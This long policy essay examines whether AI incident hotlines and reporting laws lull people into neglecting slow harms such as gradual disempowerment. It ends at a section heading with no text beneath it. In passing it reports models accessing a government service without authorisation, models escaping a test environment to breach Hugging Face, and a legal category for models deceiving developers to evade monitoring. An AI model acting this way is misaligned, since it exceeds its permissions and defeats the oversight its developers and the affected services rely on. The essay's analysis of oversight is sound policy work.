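# Do standing AI emergency institutions create false reassurance?

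## What AI emergency institutions exist and which harms they are built for

A standing AI emergency institution is a permanent hotline, notification rule or response body set up before an AI crisis occurs. Most are very new. California's reporting duty for AI developers took effect in January 2026, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, and New York's reporting law starts in January 2027. Governments modeled these institutions on the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, the accident reports that airlines and drug makers file, and the computer emergency response teams formed after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, crippled part of the early internet in 1988.

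These institutions deal mainly with acute harm, meaning damage from an event that someone can date, report and respond to. AI may also do slow harm, which accumulates without any single event that would trigger an alarm. Some critics worry that attention to acute harm comes at the expense of slow harm. Their complacency claim is that standing AI emergency institutions falsely reassure people and so reduce effort on slow harms, at a net loss. False reassurance here means that worry falls by more than the fall in risk that caused it. How much the institutions lower the risk depends on what they cover, so this section looks at their terms first.

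### A hotline: the US-China incident channel

A hotline lets two parties who might misread each other exchange messages quickly. The United States and China had discussed AI before they agreed to set up a hotline. They held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of government in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. China's foreign ministry announced a new dialogue after President Trump's 2026 visit to Beijing, as Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh recount in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

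The incident channel began as an American proposal. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and suggested that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented it as a means of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although Beijing had pressed hardest to reopen that subject. At that point, China had not accepted the idea or described it in public.

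Five days later, both governments had agreed to it as policy. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their texts, which are short and nearly identical. Each announces a dialogue in which officials exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, which neither text defines. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's State Council calls it AI, although the White House says both sides had agreed on the American term. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

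A dialogue meets on a schedule and can take up anything its members put on the agenda, including harm that develops slowly, while a channel is used only when someone decides that an event warrants a message. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had likened the U.S.-China channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the two sides would tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also noted that the channel's triggers and the content of its messages were unclear.

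In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He also expected the governments to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. The channel would carry prompt notice of serious incidents involving either country's models. He gave no start date and did not explain how anyone would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

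By 17 November, two days before the presidents met again, the US and China had not publicly specified who would staff the channel, what would qualify as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). China's public summary also left out the work on testing and human authority that Bessent expected.

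The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November did not publicly fill any of these gaps. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, but Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. The Chinese foreign ministry's account includes no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents did agree, Bessent told CNBC the next day, that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) put the leaders' next meeting in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. More than a week after Shenzhen, neither side had explained how the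 military understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The best-known AI emergency institution is the channel between the US and China, but the public record shows only an agreement to create it. That agreement still has some value. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, described the September package to the Associated Press as an attempt to make stability between the two countries more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Working officials may also have settled more than they have published. But if news of the channel has already calmed anyone, it did so before the public could know what the channel would do.

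### Notification rules: the EU, California and New York

A notification rule requires a company to tell a public authority when a certain kind of event happens. The existing rules, four of which matter most, have definitions and deadlines, unlike the US-China channel.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those for hiring or credit scoring | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Original start date 2 August 2026; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules |
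| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Companies that signed the safety chapter and make the most capable models | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Voluntary; the AI Act's own duty to report, which the Code spells out, has applied since August 2025 |
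| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents": four categories, set out below | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Incidents close to California's categories, after amendments | 72 hours | Signed December 2025; starts 1 January 2027 |

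The proposed European delay matters because Article 73's duty to report covers only high-risk systems. The duty has little effect until the rules that determine which systems are high-risk apply. The Commission proposed that those rules apply by December 2027 at the latest for most of the listed uses, and by August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover.

New York's legislators moved their own text towards California's definition, which covers four kinds of incident. A developer must report if someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results. It must report a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone. It must report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour,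 if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, "arising from a single incident".

On a plain reading, the single-incident requirement excludes a case in which a model contributes to a billion dollars of losses through a hundred thousand separate small errors, so no report would be due under that heading. The legislature had reasons for writing the law this way. A reporting office needs to know what reports to expect, and a company needs to know when it has broken the law. A duty to report "growing dependence on AI" would give neither of them anything to act on.

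The threshold also excludes some events that look like clear warnings. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patients' records. Because nobody died and nobody stole the model's weights, the case is hard to fit into any of California's categories unless the model also deceived OpenAI in the way the statute describes. It is also unclear whether the case would have merited a message over the US-China channel.

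Two provisions of these laws can apply without a sudden event. In Europe, the duty to report breaches of fundamental rights can cover harm that builds up gradually. For example, a hiring system that rejects older applicants month after month may break equality law, and the provider must report this once it establishes the link between the system and the breach. California requires the largest developers to send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, whether or not an accident has occurred. However, the European duty applies only when a breach of law can be traced to a particular system, and the Californian summaries cover only catastrophic risks.

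### Response bodies, and proposals for better ones

A response body is an organisation with staff who act after an alert. Few deal with AI alone. One is the AI security incident response team that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up in 2023, which takes reports of flaws in AI systems and coordinates repairs. California sends its incident reports to an office that ordinarily handles earthquakes and wildfires. In the European Union, reports go to national market surveillance authorities or the Commission's AI Office, which are mainly regulators and for which emergency response is secondary, if they do it at all. So far, governments have built more capacity to receive reports than to work out how to respond to them.

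Several policy researchers have tried to design the missing parts. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body with four functions: agreeing on shared definitions of AI risks and incidents, exchanging information routinely, setting procedures for notification, and consulting after an incident to review what happened. They model it on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups with technical officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists, and existing defence channels would handle military AI. They conclude from the precedents that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit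 from attending.

The narrow scope is a sensible way to survive, but it worries critics because a body that avoids broad questions will probably also avoid dealing with harm that builds slowly. However, routine information sharing gives officials a reason to meet when nothing has gone wrong, which a hotline alone does not. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also urged the two governments to make a habit of talking before they need to.

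In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, examined domestic emergency preparedness for loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. They divided the task into detecting an incident, escalating it to people with authority, and containing it, all of which assumes that somebody can detect the incident.

Escalation needs criteria that tell a duty officer whether to wake a minister, or a government whether to alert a rival. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that the United States and China have no agreed test for which incidents to report to each other, and no shared view of what to do after a report. According to EconoTimes' summary, LaRoche sees a danger that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A low threshold would produce many alerts and might teach officials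 to ignore them, while a high one would mean that no message is sent during the ambiguous early hours, when it would help most. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, and warned that distrust could delay even those. Slow harm poses a more basic difficulty, because there may never be a moment when one more step looks worse than the step before it.

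### What slow harm looks like

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, gives the fullest account of a slow harm with very large stakes. The harm is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as people hand work and decisions to AI in many small steps. The paper starts from the claim that these systems serve people as well as they do partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and culture needs people to make it and pass it on. A government that mistreats its population too badly loses revenue and cooperation.

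AI that can replace people in these roles weakens that dependence. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, because each firm automates to keep up with its competitors and each ministry automates because the work gets cheaper or better. The losses then reinforce one another. Companies that earn most of their income without human labour can spend it on shaping regulation, and a state that draws its revenue from those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else. Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system follow its operator's intentions would not be enough to stop this, because the operators are under competitive pressure. In the extreme case, people might be unable to regain control even if nearly all of them wanted it.

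Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher of AI, draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive risk is a sudden catastrophe, typically caused by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller disruptions, such as manipulation, insecure infrastructure, surveillance and economic instability, which together wear down a society's ability to absorb shocks. Eventually an event that a healthier society would have survived triggers collapse.

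Kasirzadeh's account ends in an emergency. A hotline or response team might help then, though it would be dealing with the last and perhaps least important cause. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no emergency for such institutions to respond to.

In a hypothetical medium-sized country, companies stop hiring junior accountants, lawyers and programmers over eight years, without mass layoffs, because AI systems do the work. Income tax revenue shrinks, and the treasury comes to rely on a levy on a dozen firms that run the AI systems. Ministries use those firms' models to draft regulations and summarise public comments on the drafts. Experienced civil servants retire and are not replaced. In the ninth year, a new government wins an election on a promise to tax the firms more heavily. It finds that they can threaten to leave, that they supply most of its revenue, and that no one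 on its staff can run the benefits office without their products.

Under the rules above, this country has nothing to report. No one has died or suffered serious harm to health. The power stations kept running, and each company obeyed the law, including equality law. No one stole any weights, and no model deceived its developer. The damage may far exceed a billion dollars, but it did not come from a single incident, and much of it is not property damage. It is also difficult to imagine what message anyone would send over the US-China channel.

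### How likely slow harm is

The example is easy to write, but it doesn't show how likely the harm is. Likelihood matters for the complacency claim because neglecting an unlikely harm does little damage. There are serious reasons to doubt the more extreme scenarios.

One objection is that if AI systems reliably do what their users want, people can ask them which policies would erode human influence and how to prevent it. To lose that influence, people would have to ignore excellent advice for years. The argument of Kulveit and colleagues implies that understanding the problem is not enough to solve it. A firm may know that universal automation will weaken its customers and still automate, because holding back alone would ruin it. This reply is convincing for firms but less so for states, which exist partly to solve such problems and whose voters keep their formal powers through the early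 stages of the process.

Another doubt comes from the example of pensioners, who do little paid work but hold considerable political power because they vote and own property. Perhaps everybody could live that way. But pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's labour, and whose institutions developed under that dependence. It is unclear whether political rights would last once almost nobody's labour was needed, and there are few comparable historical cases.

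The assumption that the harm will be slow is also open to doubt. Large economic changes tend to cause strikes, bank failures, lost elections and bad months of unemployment figures. If slow harm keeps producing visible crises like these, societies will get more warnings than they would if the harm were smooth, although the warnings will go to labour ministries and central banks, not AI incident offices. And if AI capabilities advance very quickly, a sudden disaster may come first, in which case the emergency institutions were the better investment.

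These arguments don't establish a probability of permanent and total disempowerment, but they suggest that it would require a long run of failures to correct course and that we shouldn't be confident it will happen. Lesser forms of slow harm require much less. Ordinary purchasing decisions can leave an office unable to do its work without a supplier's model, or lead a profession to stop training beginners. For such harms, the complacency claim does not depend on predicting whether humans will lose control.

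## The complacency claim, step by step

Slow harms could get too little effort for reasons unrelated to emergency institutions. For the complacency claim to hold, people must notice a standing AI emergency institution and take it as a sign that someone has AI risk under control. They must extend that belief from acute harms, which the institution covers, to slow harms, which it mostly doesn't. They must then worry less, demand less or take more risk. This must reduce the worry or effort that would otherwise have gone to slow harms. Finally, the loss must exceed what the institution adds.

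These are five separate statements about behaviour, and evidence for one does little for the next.

| Step | What would support it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| People notice the institution and conclude that someone has AI risk in hand | People who learn of it become more confident that AI is under control | Few people hear of it, or those who do take it as a sign of danger |
| They extend that belief to slow harms | Their confidence also rises on questions about dependence on AI or lost human influence | Their confidence rises only for accidents and attacks |
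| They relax | They support fewer safeguards, ask for smaller budgets or test models less | They feel calmer and act as before, or they do more |
| The lost effort would have gone to slow harms | Similar places without such a body do more about slow harms | Nobody was working on slow harms or about to start |
| The loss exceeds the gain | The slow risk that people leave in place is larger than the acute risk the body removes | The acute risk removed is larger |

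The hardest step to check is where the lost effort would have gone, since that requires knowing what people would have done without the institution. It is difficult to see how the US-China channel could have displaced an agreement to slow AI development, as a critic might say it did, because neither government wanted one. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, recounts that President Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that China's foreign ministry had dismissed a coordinated slowdown as fearmongering.

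### Who argues what

Several critics argue for parts of the claim. Two days after the summit, Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objected that the Cold War hotline was the wrong template. Nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, which keep them in known places under a chain of command, but most AI risk has none of these features. The article's subheading calls the channel "a symbolic hotline". This objection gives a reason to expect little protection from the channel, but doesn't show that anyone feels protected by it.

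*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) comes closer to the psychological part of the claim. It argues that audits, certificates and paperwork can improve transparency and still "create a false sense of control". Harm then moves from regulated uses of AI to unregulated ones, and regulators see success because they look only at the regulated part. But the paper is about regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, not emergency bodies, and the false sense of control mainly affects those who run the system.

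The complacency claim is also easy to confuse with a different one. Emily Bender (2024), in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, argued that talk of AI safety dangerously distracts policymakers. Her argument concerns the effects of alarm about AI, whereas the complacency claim concerns the effects of calm, so evidence on one is not evidence on the other. For instance, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which stories of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. This result counts against Bender's argument as it applies to individuals, though it leaves open what happens to government agendas and funding. It is not evidence about how a hotline affects people's concern.

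On the other side, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh want the US-China channel to have formal standing because this would signal that both governments regard AI incidents as a shared risk worth managing. If they are right, people who notice the channel may conclude that AI is dangerous enough to need one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats incident response as another layer of defence alongside technical safeguards and companies' risk management. It also describes current efforts of this kind as uneven and largely untested, so its support for them rests more on reasoning than on results.

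### Warranted and false reassurance

Some reassurance is correct. If a response body removes a tenth of the risk of an AI accident, people have reason to be roughly a tenth less worried about one. The reassurance is false if they stop worrying about accidents altogether, or if they become calmer about a slow loss of human influence, which the body does not affect. An emergency institution can therefore do its job perfectly and still produce false reassurance if people misjudge what that job is.

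They can also misjudge how well it covers acute harm. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. LawAI, a legal research group, pointed out that OpenAI might have had no legal duty to disclose this, even though several states had passed incident-reporting laws. A Californian who knew only that such a law existed would probably have expected it to apply. A report also doesn't guarantee a response. According to The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, the United States has no federal plan for responding when an AI system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

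How much reassurance is warranted depends partly on how well institutions in general adapt. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes seriously the argument that societies adapt, as they did when aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance developed standards and regulators. It answers that institutions can improve and still fall behind if the demands on them grow faster. Someone who looks only at the improvement, which is real, may wrongly conclude that institutions are keeping up.

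### Four audiences

The "people" who could become complacent include at least four groups: the public, officials, AI developers and rival states. These groups know different things and would become less careful in different ways.

For the public, the claim is probably weakest at its first step, because most people have never heard of these offices and so can't be reassured by them. Those who have heard of one can easily misjudge its limits, since few will read a statute to find out what counts as an incident. The effect is also hard to measure. Two weeks before the September summit, Hendrix (2026), in *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, described a frenzy of headlines about extinction warnings and rogue models, and a Congress hurriedly drafting bills. Worry that high tends to fall by itself, so if polls had shown a calmer public in October, the channel would have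 been only one possible reason.

Complacency also has causes unrelated to institutions. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which maps the arguments used in the AI risk debate, found six speakers who blamed complacency or denial for delays in AI safety. They attributed these attitudes to people having no gut sense of the danger and never having lived through an AI catastrophe. Both would be true with or without a hotline, so public complacency alone doesn't show that a hotline caused it.

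Officials notice the institutions, and those who work on AI will know roughly what they cover. The danger is that officials who can point to an existing body will feel less pressure to do anything else. Senator Maria Cantwell is one counter-example. In October 2026, after the two governments had agreed on their channel, she proposed a secure hotline with China as part of a plan that also included mandatory federal safety standards and independent audits, as reported in IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026). The existing channel evidently hadn't satisfied her. However, her standards would address acute dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and systems beyond human control. Her plan is evidence against the idea that hotlines make politicians relax about AI in general, but it leaves open whether hotlines draw attention away from slow harms.

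Preparation might even embolden officials. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that a government facing a runaway AI system may have to restrict or shut down critical infrastructure, and will hesitate if this would leave people without food and water. Stockpiles and emergency plans make that decision easier. On this account, a better-prepared government acts more forcefully rather than becoming complacent, although again only in an emergency.

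Officials can also be lenient with companies for reasons that outsiders may mistake for complacency. AI safety institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, need companies' cooperation to get access to those models. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), this dependence creates a risk of industry capture and reduces willingness to pursue tougher enforcement. A critic who saw weak enforcement after a new institute opened might infer that the institute had made the government less worried, but officials could be as worried as ever and afraid of losing access.

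AI developers are the least likely to misunderstand the rules, since they have to comply with them. If they respond badly, the cause is more likely to be self-interest than confusion. They might test less because a public agency will share the burden of an accident, or cite the agency when they lobby against stricter laws. Surveys of how safe developers feel would miss both, so testing budgets, release schedules and lobbying records would be better evidence.

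For rival states, much of the purpose of a hotline is to make each government less afraid of the other's next move, which is valuable when the fear is mistaken but dangerous when it is justified. In an article on military hotlines with China, The Washington Times (2020) reported warnings that American officers could waste the first minutes of an attack trying to reach counterparts who had no intention of answering, and that a faked call could give the Pentagon "a false sense of security". This is a clear case of false reassurance, but it concerns an attack. Believing a faked call would not make a general calmer about automation, so for rival states the claim tends to fail at the step from acute to slow harms.

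### When would the loss exceed the gain?

To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of an acute AI disaster is 2% and an emergency body removes a tenth of it, or 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the risk of an equally bad slow disaster is 5% and a full effort against it would remove a fifth, or 1 point. If the benefit of work on slow harm is proportional to the amount of work, the body does net harm only if it cuts that work by more than 20%, because a 20% cut would lose 0.2 points, as much as the body gained.

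The next example changes only how well the body works. If it removes a hundredth of the acute risk, perhaps because nobody answers the phone, the gain is 0.02 points, and a cut of just over 2% in work on slow harm is enough to make the body harmful overall. If it removes half the acute risk, the gain is 1 point, and even ending all work on slow harm would only cancel that out. The same amount of complacency can therefore be negligible beside the body's benefit or outweigh it, and the worst case is a useless body that people trust.

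The early steps matter here because fewer people remain after each one. If half of those working on slow harm notice the body, half of those think it covers slow harm, and half of those give up as a result, effort falls by 12.5%, well short of the original 20%.

The critics face a further difficulty because the example starts from a full effort against slow harm, and the world may be making far less than that. If the actual effort is a tenth of the full one, it removes 0.1 points of risk. The body could eliminate all of that effort and still come out 0.2 points ahead. To do net harm, it would have to prevent effort that doesn't exist yet, such as a political movement that would otherwise have formed. This is possible, but much harder to observe than a budget cut.

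### Sahoo's model of policy myopia

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) comes closest to stating the claim formally. Policy myopia is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks. Sahoo argues that in a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, policy myopia would lead to gradual disempowerment through three mechanisms.

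The argument describes three mechanisms, each of which makes the others worse. In "salience capture", AI systems that select information by how much attention it attracts put sudden, emotional events first, and governments spend money on those events even when they know a slower problem matters more. In the "capacity cascade", each crisis uses up money and analysts, and people who could forecast slow risks leave because their work keeps getting interrupted, until the government can no longer do prevention. In "value lock-in", AI systems keep pursuing the goals people gave them in, say, 2026, after human values have changed and officials have lost the skill to object.

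Sahoo puts part of this into an equation. Let C be human capacity to contest and change what AI systems recommend, and D the share of decisions that people hand to those systems. Each year C is multiplied by

1 − δD − α

where δ is the rate at which delegation erodes capacity and α is the loss from disuse, which applies only when the capacity lies idle. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09. With every decision delegated and the staff idle, capacity shrinks by 17% a year and halves in under four years. A second relation makes D rise as C falls, which closes the loop.

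In the simulations, capacity passes the point of no return after 15 to 20 years. Standard remedies, such as public registers where people can challenge AI decisions, delay this to 25 to 35 years. With other values of δ and α, the time ranges from 8 to 50 years. Capacity still passes that point in every such run, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust.

The simulated decline follows from the form of the equation. Capacity can stay level or fall but never rise, because δ, D and α can't be negative and there is no term for hiring, retraining or reform after a scandal. Changing the values only changes the speed of the decline. Sahoo also reports that a thorough redesign of government, including protected budgets for prevention, would let capacity recover, but nothing in the published equation could produce a recovery. The simulation shows what would follow if the feedbacks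 existed, but data are needed to establish whether they do.

Sahoo's data on American federal spending give the claim little support. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of the federal budget to about 52%. If $150 billion had been 86% of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but it was more than ten times that. Sahoo acknowledges other limits, including reliance on one country and uncertainty in δ and α.

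Even a sound version of this model would support a different claim from the complacency claim. In the model, governments neglect slow harms because crises keep alarming them, which can happen without anyone feeling reassured. Sahoo gets closer to false reassurance with "legitimacy laundering", an idea that appears in an appendix but not in the equations. People see that a register has recorded their objections and that auditors have apparently reviewed them, but they don't notice that the auditors are also AI systems and that objections almost never succeed. The register makes the process look fair, and the government uses that appearance to hand over still more decisions.

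## Symbolic policy and security theater

People in Sahoo's example trust a complaints register because it looks fair. Scholars of politics and organisations studied that kind of trust long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Their usual term was symbolic policy, which means a measure whose main effect is on what people believe the authorities are doing. Security theater, a narrower idea from writing on crime and terrorism, refers to measures that make people feel safer but do little to protect them.

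Symbolic policy and security theater overlap but are not the same. An executive pay plan that a company announces and never uses can be symbolic, although it has nothing to do with safety. A useless checkpoint can be security theater even if nobody benefits from the calm it produces, whereas in the classic account of symbolic policy somebody does benefit. A useless measure that nobody believes in is neither symbolic policy nor security theater.

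### Edelman on why the public stays quiet

The American political scientist Murray Edelman was puzzled that consumers didn't complain when laws that Congress passed to protect them from large companies did little for them. His *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) called this absence of protest quiescence. The argument became the core of his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964).

Edelman argued that some groups want resources from a policy, such as a licence or the freedom to merge, while others want a sign that somebody is controlling a threat. A broadcasting company that wants a licence employs lawyers, reads every ruling and knows what it stands to lose. Each of its listeners has only a small stake and no time to read rulings. They are reassured to hear that a commission exists to protect the public interest, and they stop paying attention, so the company can deal with the commission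 without public scrutiny.

Edelman's book also argues, in a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib (2010), that reassuring legal symbols let organised groups claim more than they could have without them. One example was the Federal Communications Commission, which wrote most emphatically about broadcasters' public duties when it was letting ownership concentrate or licences change hands at inflated prices. If the same holds for AI, developers could win looser rules because an incident office exists.

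On this basis, the Econlib post predicted that banks would extract money from the public more efficiently with Elizabeth Warren, who was then setting up a federal bureau for consumer finance, in place. By its own count, the bureau later secured about $21 billion in refunds and other relief for consumers. Banks also spent years trying to weaken it, which would be odd if it were helping them by reassuring the public. Nobody knows what banks would have earned without the bureau, so this doesn't refute Edelman, but it suggests that a visible regulator may also be effective.

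A larger problem is that Edelman's evidence can't show why people are quiet. Edelman concedes at the start of the 1960 article that they may not care, may think protest is futile, or may be satisfied by a policy, but then concentrates on satisfaction. The reason is crucial to the complacency claim because only satisfied people have been lulled. Edelman supports the argument with histories of regulation and psychological research on how anxious people handle ambiguity, neither of which can be used to distinguish satisfied radio listeners from resigned ones.

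It is also unclear how much deception the theory requires. Morstein-Marx, a historian of ancient Rome, summarises it as a model in which ruling elites engineer the acquiescence of the masses. But a legislator can vote for a weak law while sincerely believing it is strong, and the public would react the same way.

### Structures that nobody uses

In 1977, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained how organisations produce empty structures without planning to deceive anyone. An organisation needs the support of outsiders, who expect a proper hospital, school or ministry to have certain offices and procedures, so it sets them up whether or not they help with the work. Often they get in the way, and staff work around them while keeping the official structure in place. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling. It lasts because people avoid inspecting the structure closely and assume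 one another's good faith.

A ministry might open an AI incident desk because other ministries have one, give it to an official who already has a full job, and keep handling real failures through phone calls between engineers. The desk would do little, but the country might still respond well. This gap between an institution's formal structure and its actual practice, known as decoupling, can hide competence as well as neglect, though critics of symbolic institutions tend to mention only the neglect.

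Shareholders' reactions to executive pay plans let researchers measure how an audience responds to decoupling. In the 1980s, many American investors wanted chief executives' pay to depend on long-term results, and companies announced incentive plans that would do this. Some never granted anything under the plan. In *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) followed 408 large companies and found 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991. Companies left 102 of these unused.

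Share prices rose whether or not companies carried out their plans. Over the two days around the announcement, companies that did beat their expected returns by 1.85%, and those that didn't beat theirs by 2.13%. More than a year later the gains were 1.59% and 1.96%, so investors still hadn't penalised the unused plans. Companies with unused plans gained 2.83% if they explained that the plan would align managers' interests with those of shareholders, and 1.37% if they gave no such explanation.

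Companies with unused plans also made fewer real reforms. Investor groups wanted companies to stop letting one person serve as both chief executive and chair of the board, which supervises the chief executive. In the three years after a company adopted a plan it didn't use, its odds of separating the two jobs were less than half those of a comparable company with no plan.

Westphal and Zajac's result is close to a direct demonstration of false reassurance. The investors had money at stake, the researchers knew which plans were empty, and the empty plans raised share prices about as much as the real ones. But a rising share price doesn't prove that investors believed the announcement. An investor who suspects a plan is empty will still buy if others seem likely to, and Westphal and Zajac describe investors as guessing at one another's reactions.

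Powerful chief executives might also explain the result on board reform. Earlier work by the same researchers found that companies with powerful chief executives were more likely to leave plans unused, and such executives are also well placed to keep both jobs. The researchers adjusted for the board's prior power, but no such adjustment is perfect. The result also may not apply to the general public, because companies mailed these announcements to their shareholders, while the public gets no such notice about an AI incident office.

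### Fantasy documents and the Exxon Valdez

Emergency plans are especially easy to separate from actual practice, because years may pass before anyone needs them. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke examined plans for nuclear meltdowns, nuclear attacks and giant oil spills, and called many of them "fantasy documents". Clarke argued that these plans had no chance of working but served as symbols of control for both the organisations and the public.

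One of Clarke's cases was the plan for oil spills in Prince William Sound, Alaska, where tankers carry oil from the trans-Alaska pipeline. Alyeska, the oil companies' pipeline consortium, had prepared for a spill of 200,000 barrels. The plan allowed five hours to get a barge of clean-up equipment to a site about 30 miles away, in summer and in daylight. Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef about 28 miles from the terminal and spilled about 257,000 barrels.

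The planners had anticipated a spill of roughly the right size and distance, but nobody had loaded the barge. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, the barge took almost ten hours longer to arrive than the plan allowed, and could have arrived on time if it had been ready at the dock.

The barge would not have saved the coast even if it had arrived on time. The officials who approved the plan had reason to know this, because the plan predicted oil on the shore even after a far smaller spill in ideal conditions. Their approval could still mislead others. Clarke's *Organizational Foresight*, a separate study of the spill, describes a "spurious consensus" in which people wrongly assume that everyone has agreed on how large a risk is and accepted it. People can easily make that mistake when several agencies have signed a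 plan.

*A Report to the President*, the federal government's 1989 review, put complacency at the centre of the disaster. It attributed that complacency to the more than 8,700 shipments that had passed through the sound without serious incident. That record had lulled Exxon, Alyeska, the state and the federal government, and would have done so even without a plan. Alaska was also unusual in requiring a plan. Many states left such preparation to the industry, so without the fantasy document Alaska might have had no plan at all.

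The Alaska Oil Spill Commission (1990) wrote that local residents had dreaded a tanker catastrophe since the late 1960s, but that many had come to discount the risk. Others had not, including Riki Ott, a marine biologist who fished in the region. On the evening before the grounding, she told a meeting in the town of Valdez that a large spill would happen eventually.

The failure led to better preparation. After 1989, tugs escorted loaded tankers through the sound, Alyeska kept response equipment ready on the water, and crews held regular drills. Preparation improved less elsewhere. When a BP well leaked into the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, reporters found that the company's regional response plan listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the wildlife to protect. The University of Chicago Press' *Lee Clarke on the Disaster Response—or Lack Thereof—in the Gulf* presented the response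 as an example of what the book had predicted.

### Responsible Care: fewer accidents, more pollution

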